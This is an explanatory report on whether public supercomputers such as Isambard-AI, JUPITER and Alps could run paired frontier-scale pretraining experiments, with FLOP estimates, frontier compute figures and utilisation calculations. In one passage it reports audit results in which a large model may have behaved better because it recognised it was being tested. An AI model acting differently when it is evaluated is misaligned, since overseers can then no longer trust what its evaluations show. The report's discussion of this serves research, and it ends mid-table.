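# Whether national research supercomputers can host frontier-scale pretraining experiments

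## Pretraining experiments, control arms and public supercomputers

A pretraining experiment tests how an AI model's training text or training method affects what the finished model does. Researchers train a language model from scratch with one deliberate change, such as leaving a topic out of its training text, and compare it with a second model trained the same way without the change. So far they have mostly done this with models far smaller than the ones the public uses. The largest models, known as frontier models, belong to a few companies that seldom publish their data or training methods. National research supercomputers, which governments pay for and many sciences share, are among the few machines outside those companies that might be big enough for an experiment at that scale.

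### What happens in pretraining

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The probabilities it gives for a text depend on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start at random values. In pretraining, a computer feeds text to the model, compares its prediction with the actual next token, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The last part of pretraining, often about a tenth, uses better or more specialised text and is called midtraining.

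A pretrained model can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers produce that behaviour through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems with checkable solutions.

Developers can also resume pretraining a finished model. Swiss public institutions did this with Apertus, a family of models with open data and code. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained the first version from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, then trained the existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion more to add images and sound. Continuing takes a fraction of the compute needed to start again, so researchers with a question about training data would rather answer it by continuing from an existing model.

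### Why some questions need a run from the start

Continued training can add to what a model has learned much more easily than it can remove it, because the effects of the first 15 trillion tokens are still in the parameters when the new training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training (a step is one update of the parameters) can undo the safeguards that developers add to finished open models. The study's own models, trained from the start on text without the dangerous biology, withstood up to 10,000 steps. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when it has never read about a subject therefore has to train one from the start on text that leaves the subject out.

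Identifying causes is another difficulty. A model may reproduce a sentence word for word because the sentence is simple or because it appeared many times in the training text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that researchers can rarely separate the two by studying the finished model. They therefore trained their own models and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions at random, some once and some as often as 256 times, so that repetition was unrelated to content. They also trained six small models with the text inserted at different phases of pretraining. These models tended to forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training, which no adjustment to a finished model could have shown.

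Some questions can be answered without a full pretraining run. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text and found that adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout. This saves compute for experiments that add data, but the researchers could know it only because they had also done the full-length run.

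### The control arm

An intervention run is a training run with one deliberate change. Its result is hard to interpret without a control arm, which is a matching run without the change. The two runs together make a pair. For example, Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text, and that model chose the harmful option in 31 percent of a set of test scenarios. The control model, trained on the unfiltered text, chose it in 45 percent.

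Using another team's published model as the control would save money, but the change being tested may be too small for that comparison to work. In the larger of the two text collections that Wei and colleagues used, the inserted passages made up 0.016 percent of the tokens. Models from different teams differ in their text sources, the order of their training data, their tokenizers, and often their architecture. Any of these differences could mask the effect of such a small change, and nobody could tell afterwards which difference had caused the result.

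A proper control arm has as many parameters as the intervention run and trains on as many tokens. It therefore needs just as much computation, so a project should budget for both runs.

### Measuring the size of a run

The usual measure is FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second.) Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the standard estimate comes from. To make a prediction, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. Altogether:

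**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The European Commission's AI Office (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which sets extra requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

Two hypothetical models mark the ends of the relevant compute range. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 10^25 FLOP. One with 300 billion parameters, trained on 56 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5.6 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. The second needs about ten times as much compute because it has three times as many parameters and is trained on about 3.3 times as many tokens.

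The formula leaves out some work, mainly the operations that relate the tokens of a passage to one another, which grow with the length of the passage, but the omission is small in practice. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, while *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24. An error of 6 or 7 percent hardly matters when the two target sizes differ by a factor of ten.

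A much more important adjustment applies to mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent ones. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula counts only the active parameters, the ones used for a given token, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still defines the standard estimate this way. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active for any one token, would therefore need the same 10^25 FLOP to train on 17 trillion tokens as the first case above. Using its total parameter count would overstate the compute by a factor of ten.

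### Why small models may not settle the matter

Training a model with a hundredth of the parameters on a hundredth of the tokens takes one ten-thousandth of the compute. If the results carried over to large models, pretraining experiments would not need a supercomputer.

Results from small training runs often carry over to large ones when the experiment changes the model's design. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, searched hundreds of settings for each size, and used the results to predict the loss (the average prediction error) of a model with 268 million. The method relies on the fact that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal. This no longer holds when the data change, so a lower loss doesn't show which model is more capable. They conclude that small runs have "limited ability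 to predict large-scale outcomes" in experiments on data. Even with the data fixed, small sampling errors grew large when they extrapolated far beyond the sizes they had trained.

*DataDecide* (2025) is more encouraging. It compared models trained on 25 different text collections. The ranking of the collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two would be better at 1 billion in about 80 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is useful for choosing training text on a limited budget, but the prediction was still wrong about one time in five, over only a sevenfold increase in model size and on the fairly simple question of which text gives better benchmark scores.

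Some effects cannot appear in a small model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on certain benchmarks models score no better than chance until the training budget is large, so a small intervention model and its small control would both score at chance. Tice and colleagues had to test behaviour with multiple-choice scenarios because their models were too weak for long tasks with tools.

Researchers scaling up an experiment must decide whether to keep the number of added documents constant or their share of the training data. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the whole collection, so a model memorises a password that occurs once in a small collection better than the same password occurring once in a large one. Other effects may depend on the absolute number of documents, and Tice and colleagues leave this open for the behaviour they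 studied. If a small experiment adds 5 billion tokens to a run of 500 billion, the addition equals one percent of the run. In a run of 17 trillion tokens, keeping the number constant would still mean adding 5 billion tokens, or 0.03 percent, while keeping the share constant would mean adding 170 billion. A single small experiment cannot show which of the two would reproduce its result.

None of this proves that results from small experiments are wrong for large models, but researchers still have to check them at a much larger scale.

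| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP by the formula | Runs of this size in 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in *DataDecide* | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 | about 17,000 |
| Largest by Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | about 400 |
| *Apertus*, larger model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
| Invented case, lower | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 |
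| Invented case, upper | 300 billion | 56 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.1 |

The Apertus run used a public machine and came within a factor of two of the lower target. But it was a single run with no control arm, because its makers wanted to produce a good model rather than to test a change.

### What a national research supercomputer is

Governments build these machines for science in general, and training language models is a recent use that competes with the older ones. The Swiss Confederation funds CSCS, the centre that runs the country's machine, and Swiss and international researchers use it free of charge, according to CSCS's *An Engine for Innovation and Cutting-Edge Research in Switzerland* (2026). CSCS's current project list includes particle physics, the rotation of plasma in fusion devices, the binding of biological molecules, and a model for finding computer code. In Britain, the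 University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports close to 4,000 users in the first twelve months, on projects ranging from Alzheimer's disease to cameras that spot illness in dairy cows. In every call for time on Isambard-AI, applicants have asked for more than was available.

Researchers apply for time on public supercomputers. Helmholtz's *New exascale computer* explains that time on the German machine is awarded through scientific review, and that companies may apply on the same terms as universities if they publish their results. Successful applicants receive an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time under published rules, usually with a deadline for using it.

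The unit of computing time is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU (the kind of chip that does the arithmetic in AI training) in use for one hour. A thousand GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, the entry-level British award is up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and the largest open call has offered up to 1.4 million. The main training run of the larger Apertus model took around 6 million.

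Four systems come into question:

- Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public computing facility and the larger of the two machines that *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists under the government's AI Research Resource.
- JUPITER, at the Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, is Europe's first exascale computer, which means that it can do 10^18 high-precision operations per second, and Helmholtz's *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts* (2025) announced about 15 million GPU-hours on it for AI research in a single competition.
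- Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), is the machine on which the Swiss institutions trained Apertus.
- The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, is an American programme in which the National Science Foundation, NSF, brings together computing from federal centres, universities and more than 25 private partners.

NAIRR is the least suited to frontier-scale pretraining. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has served about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024. It grows through donations, such as the million GPU-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park that NSF announced. A large pretraining run normally needs thousands of GPUs working in sync on one fast network, which is hard to assemble from GPU-hours spread across many providers.

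A pair of runs at the lower size would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the computation used to train the larger Apertus model. A pair at the upper size would take about thirty times as much as that model. Could one of these machines run such a pair, what would it cost, and under what rules could a research team get the computing time?

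## How much computation frontier training runs use

Training runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are sensible targets only if they are relevant to the amount of computation companies use. Most companies keep their figures secret, so until December 2026 almost all the available figures for the strongest closed models were outsiders' estimates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then released a figure that was lower than many outsiders had guessed.

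### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by the usual outside estimate. The run lasted 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run.

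That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval from four to six. If fivefold growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be around 5 × 10^27.

Estimates for 2026's models are lower. The New York Times estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, includes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Mythos took around 10^27.

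### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some of them much less. His statement covers models that advanced the state of the art, not only those trained with relatively little compute.

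The same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese account of the two posts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan explains the low totals by saying that algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's total compute is now a poor guide to its abilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

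The total apparently includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a program or another model scores its attempts. backslashN (2026) relays this clarification from McCandlish in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If so, pretraining alone used less computation than the total.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the models most relevant here. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute, notes in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines, using more than 10^26. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, and also guesses that Opus 4.8 was trained partly on the outputs of Mythos 5. A model trained that way benefits from computation not counted in its own total, so a public team without a larger model's outputs to train on would need more computation to get the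 same result.

The figure is also hard to apply to other companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
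| Claude Mythos | 2026 | around 10^27 | Greenblatt's guess |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | New York Times estimate |
| Most Claude models of the year | 2026 | below 10^26 | Anthropic |

### How outsiders estimate a run

One method starts from the hardware. An estimator multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the length of the run in seconds, and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Suppose a company trains on 30,000 GPUs with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, for 90 days, at 40 percent utilisation:

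**30,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP**

Outsiders don't know any of these inputs exactly. Reasonable guesses might be 20,000 to 40,000 GPUs, a duration of 60 to 120 days and utilisation of 30 to 50 percent. Together these give a total of between 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, almost a sevenfold range.

The number of chips in one run is the hardest input to get. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power each big developer uses, which differs from what it owns because some developers mainly rent. But these totals don't show how a company divides its chips among training, experiments and serving customers. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon and Anthropic run in New Carlisle, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilisation,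 the whole site could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Anyone who guesses the size of a Claude run from Anthropic's available computing power, as Greenblatt did for Mythos, must also guess how much of it went into one model.

The other method uses the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens. Nesov's revision after the disclosure shows how errors build up in it. The earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of text per parameter. The revised guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

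- Before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26
- After: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The compute estimate fell fourfold even though neither input changed by more than a factor of two. The estimate depends on the parameter count both directly and through the number of tokens, so any error in the parameter count is squared.

The number format used in training is another uncertainty. Older chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and a FLOP count weights both equally. Nesov had assumed 8-bit for Opus and now leans towards 16-bit. With this many unknowns, an outside estimate for a closed model could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the difference between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP means little.

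### Three meanings of "frontier-scale"

People use "frontier-scale" in at least three senses, and a machine might be big enough for one and too small for another.

Under an equal-FLOP standard, a run counts as frontier-scale if it uses about as many operations as the largest runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers one definition that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and forecasts that 14 to 16 models a year will meet it through 2028. The cut-off is 5 × 10^25 FLOP measured against Grok 4 and close to 10^26 FLOP measured against the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A run of 10^26 FLOP meets both cut-offs, though the second only barely, and a run of 10^25 FLOP meets neither.

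One definition counts a training run as frontier-scale if the resulting model is about as capable as the best current ones. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that less than 10^26 operations can be enough for a team with Anthropic's methods and data, but a university consortium has neither.

A run counts as large enough if its model is big and capable enough to show the effect under study, so the size needed depends on the question. Wei and colleagues could study memorisation in small models, but the models Tice and colleagues trained were too weak for long tasks with tools.

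Kaplan published figures showing an effect that might take a large run to study. Anthropic post-trained four models of different sizes in the same period, then scored their misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Alignment training seems to work better on a stronger pretrained model. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested and might have behaved better for that reason. Still, if the trend is real, an experiment on how pretraining text affects later alignment training could have different results at Haiku's size and at Fable's.

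The third sense is the relevant one for a pretraining experiment, and it helps public machines because the size needed does not rise every time a company trains something bigger. However, nobody knows that size in advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to OpenAI's published loss curve by remarking that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Until someone can predict this, researchers will use the size of current commercial models as a rough substitute, returning to the other two senses.

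### What 10^25 FLOP buys now

As training methods improve, the same number of operations (FLOP) produces a more capable model. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, its efficiency gain is threefold, and a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method matches a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one. Published estimates of the yearly gain differ greatly, mostly because they measure different things.

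In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gain directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe and a public text collection, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

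The largest runs in the experiments used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the lower target of 10^25 FLOP, so the measured gain may be too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, switching to a mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25 FLOP.

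At the other extreme, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. The median reduction is 16-fold a year, and the mean is 44-fold or 60-fold depending on which models the analysis includes. Missing data probably inflate these figures. For example, OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but there is no good estimate of o1's compute, so the calculation starts from Grok 3's very large run, which makes the savings from later models look huge.

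Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 give a gain of about threefold, which is between the two. The table applies the three rates to the 45 months from GPT-4's release to December 2026.

| Gain per year | Gain over 45 months | What 10^25 FLOP now is worth in 2023 methods | FLOP now needed to match GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 11-fold | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
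| 3-fold | 62-fold | 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 33,000-fold | 3 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^20 |

The bottom row can't be right, because it would put the 1-billion-parameter models in *DataDecide* level with GPT-4. A 16-fold gain may describe how fast others catch up in the year after a new ability appears, but it does not compound for nearly four years.

The middle row is plausible and perhaps too cautious for the best private methods. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a run that matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about half the compute of GPT-3 (roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP). The compute saving was 48-fold on the company's private code, 45-fold on recent research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. The comparisons used loss on text that the models had not seen, before any post-training.

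A public team has to work with published methods, though, and Patel and Han measured those, so the top row is safer for planning. Even in that row, 10^25 FLOP used today is equivalent to about five GPT-4 runs.

How far that is from current commercial models depends on what happened to pretraining in between, and OpenAI's loss curve suggests that for a long time not much did. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on it. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A public run of 10^25 could then plausibly produce a pretrained model comparable to the ones under the commercial products of 2025. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text.)

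The gap opened again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found loss falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The curve doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better methods and how much from larger runs. If it was mostly methods, and the companies keep them private, 10^25 FLOP on a public machine now produces a model further behind the frontier than it would have a year earlier.

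### How much of the total is pretraining

The published totals include reinforcement learning, which a pretraining experiment does not have to reproduce. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, reinforcement learning for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning compute then grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining by the time of Grok 4.

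Growth at that speed had to end soon afterwards, because a stage that already uses as much computation as pretraining and grows tenfold every four months would use a thousand times as much within a year. No company has the chips for that. An even split of computation between pretraining and that stage is a reasonable working assumption for a large model in 2026, though the share surely varies between models.

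The intervention run and its control arm need to match only a frontier model's pretraining compute, because the deliberate change is in the pretraining text or method. If half of training compute went to pretraining, Grok 4's pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumption, a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in total would have used 4 × 10^25 for pretraining, only four times the lower target.

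Skipping most post-training saves computation, but it also leaves out much of what makes commercial models capable. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, according to 机器之心. Three successive Claude Sonnet models likewise have an identical loss of 0.279, while their scores climb from 130 to 140.5. A pair of models with frontier-scale pretraining and only light post-training would therefore be weaker than similar commercial models. This hardly matters for studying memorisation or what a model knows, but it could matter a great deal for studying how an AI agent behaves, and the team would then need to set aside computation for some reinforcement learning on both models.

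### The targets: 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP per run

The lower target, 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, is half of GPT-4's total and 1/25 of the estimate for Grok 4's pretraining, so it is not frontier-scale in compute. With published methods, it should still produce a model stronger than GPT-4 was before post-training.

The upper target, 10^26 operations, is more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models, including reinforcement learning. It is less than half of the estimate for Grok 4's pretraining, and the largest models of 2026 may have used even more. A public team that reached it would match many commercial models in training computation, but probably not in ability. Both the lower and upper targets are also thresholds in AI laws.

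## From advertised speed to usable training compute

The targets of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are total amounts of computation, but supercomputer operators advertise speeds, which no training run comes close to reaching. The advertised speeds are usually for lower-precision arithmetic than most pretraining uses, and they exclude the time chips spend waiting for data, each other or repairs. On Isambard-AI, a well-run pretraining job would reach about a twentieth of the advertised speed.

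### What "21 exaflops" means

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* credits Isambard-AI with "over 21 exaflops of AI performance", where an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), a paper by members of the team that built the machine, specifies that this figure is for 8-bit arithmetic. The suppliers fitted 5,448 GH200 modules, each with one Hopper GPU, within the university's 5-megawatt power limit. The advertised speed is therefore about 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, which a Hopper GPU can reach only with 8-bit numbers and a shortcut called sparsity.

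A chip stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and 16 bits about 65,000. The chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but their rounding errors can spoil a long training run, so many open projects, including Apertus, have trained in 16-bit.

If two out of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, an Nvidia chip can skip their multiplications, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as done in its peak figures with sparsity. A model in pretraining doesn't normally have zeros in that pattern, so the chip has to do all the multiplications.

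Without 8-bit numbers or sparsity, the peak is about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU. Engineers call this dense 16-bit arithmetic. For the whole machine:

**5,448 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s**

That is a quarter of the headline figure, and it is still only a theoretical maximum.

Headline figures also mislead people who compare machines, so counting GPUs is safer than comparing exaflops. Germany's JUPITER has around 24,000 of the same modules as Isambard-AI, more than four times as many. Yet insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) puts it at more than 40 exaflops for AI, only about twice Isambard-AI's figure. Forty exaflops works out at 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, which the chip can reach in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. An older slide deck, Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Current Status and Future Directions* (2024), gives more than 70 exaflops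 for the same number of chips.

The Top500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. JUPITER is called "exascale" because of its speed on that measure. Isambard-AI reaches about 0.2 exaflops on it, so its speed is 21, 5.4 or 0.2 exaflops depending on the arithmetic. Only the 5.4-exaflop figure is a useful starting point for estimating the compute available to a training run.

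### What Apertus got out of its chips

A chip reaches its peak speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy in every cycle. A large training run can't achieve this because no single GPU can hold the model. The Apertus team assigned successive groups of layers to different nodes (individual computers within the machine) and split each layer's calculations among the four GPUs of a node. It then ran many copies of this arrangement, each on different text. The GPUs constantly exchange results, and some wait while others finish.

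Electric power also limits usable compute. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that in language-model training, the GH200 usually reaches its power limit before it gets too hot. The team gained some speed by slowing the memory and giving the saved power to the arithmetic cores.

The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model is the best available guide to what remains after these losses, because its team trained it on thousands of GH200s and published both the work done and the time taken. As *Apertus* reports, the main run took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours:

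**6.74 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 6 million GPU-hours ≈ 1.12 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour**

This is the running rate, the training work one GPU does in an hour when the run is going well. It equals 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 32 percent of the dense 16-bit peak. That utilisation is at the low end of the 30 to 50 percent that outsiders might assume for a company.

The team also measured speed in tokens, which makes a check possible. At full scale each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. Training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, so each token cost about 4.5 × 10^11:

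**723 × 4.5 × 10^11 ≈ 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s**

That is 33 percent of the peak, within a few percent of the result from the GPU-hours. Both calculations use the same FLOP total, so the check isn't fully independent, but the token speed and the GPU-hours are separate figures. The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, processed 6,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its utilisation was about 34 percent, so utilisation doesn't seem to depend much on model size.

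### Counting the lost time

The 6 million GPU-hours exclude the time spent loading the model, the slow early stretches, the failures and the downtime. A research team's budget has to include much of this time, because a team that holds 4,096 GPUs generally uses up 4,096 GPU-hours every hour, whether or not the model is training.

The Apertus team estimates that, once the software is in good order, the same model would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs with overheads counted:

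- 4,096 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ 8.8 million GPU-hours
- 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 8.8 million GPU-hours ≈ 0.76 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

This all-in rate is 21 percent of the dense 16-bit peak. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 4,096 GPUs would process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days. The estimate therefore leaves about a third of the schedule for everything other than steady training.

The all-in rate is less certain than the running rate because it rests on the team's estimate for a repeat of the run, made after they had fixed faults in drivers, storage and networking. The rate is at least compatible with the actual production run, which Coles and colleagues say lasted roughly three months and used between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs at different times. A team new to a machine should still expect to do worse at the start.

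Some of a machine's nodes are also out of service at any given time. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on large computers, records that Isambard-AI used 1,260 of its 1,362 nodes, or 92.5 percent, for its first Top500 test in June 2025. This share is only a rough guide to normal availability, because the machine was new and operators may leave nodes out of a test for other reasons. JUPITER's test that month, which used only 79 percent of its nodes, is a weaker guide. The machine was still in trial operation, and cloudmagazin (2025) reports that some racks were switched off because the system was running too hot.

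The table applies each deduction to Isambard-AI in turn.

| What the figure describes | FLOP/s | Share of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak with sparsity | 21.6 × 10^18 | 100% |
| 8-bit peak, dense | 10.8 × 10^18 | 50% |
| 16-bit peak, dense | 5.4 × 10^18 | 25% |
| Training at the running rate | 1.7 × 10^18 | 8% |
| Training at the all-in rate | 1.15 × 10^18 | 5.3% |
| The same with 92.5% of nodes in service | 1.07 × 10^18 | 4.9% |

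### Whether the rates carry over to other machines

Alps and Isambard-AI are both HPE Cray EX systems with four GH200 modules per node and the same type of network, which gives each GPU a connection of 200 gigabits per second. JUPITER has a different manufacturer and network, but its nodes also hold four Grace-Hopper modules each. *JUPITER* (von St. Vieth, 2025) lists the GPU as an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory, as on Isambard-AI.

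In the Top500 tests, which use 64-bit arithmetic, JUPITER reached 42.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU and Isambard-AI reached 43.0 × 10^12, according to Lockwood. Dividing Alps's result by its total number of GH200s gives about 40 × 10^12. These small differences suggest that a training run would go about as fast on any of the three. However, the tests lasted only 58 minutes on Isambard-AI and 107 minutes on JUPITER, too short to show how often a machine would interrupt a job that runs for months.

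Extrapolating to larger runs is riskier. The Apertus team trained the same model with the same batch size (the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates) on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. At 4,096, each GPU worked at 80 percent of its speed in the smallest test, because it did less calculation between exchanges of data with other GPUs. This implies that utilisation fell from about 41 to 33 percent. A run on all of JUPITER would use almost six times as many GPUs, and efficiency would fall further if nothing else changed.

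A team could enlarge the batch to keep every GPU supplied with work. But the model would then update its parameters fewer times for the same amount of text, and past some point a larger batch mostly wastes computation. A larger model would also give each GPU more work, because it needs more arithmetic per token. The two effects may roughly cancel for a model of 300 billion parameters, but the Apertus measurements stop at 4,096 GPUs, so any figure for a single run across a whole machine the size of JUPITER is an extrapolation. Splitting the GPUs between two simultaneous runs, as a pair would allow, halves the number that each run has to keep busy.

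Apertus is also not a mixture-of-experts model. Such models often keep their experts on different GPUs, which then exchange more data for each operation, so utilisation could well be lower.

Memory is not a serious obstacle. The 70-billion-parameter model needed at least 32 GPUs to fit, so a 300-billion-parameter model would need about 140 if the requirement grows in proportion to model size. A run of this length would use thousands of GPUs anyway.

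### A year of each machine

A machine's yearly supply of GPU-hours is its number of GPUs times 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Multiplying that supply by either rate gives the training work the machine could do in a year if it did nothing else.

| Machine | GPUs | Dense 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | GPU-hours a year | FLOP a year, all-in rate | FLOP a year, running rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5.4 × 10^18 | 48 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
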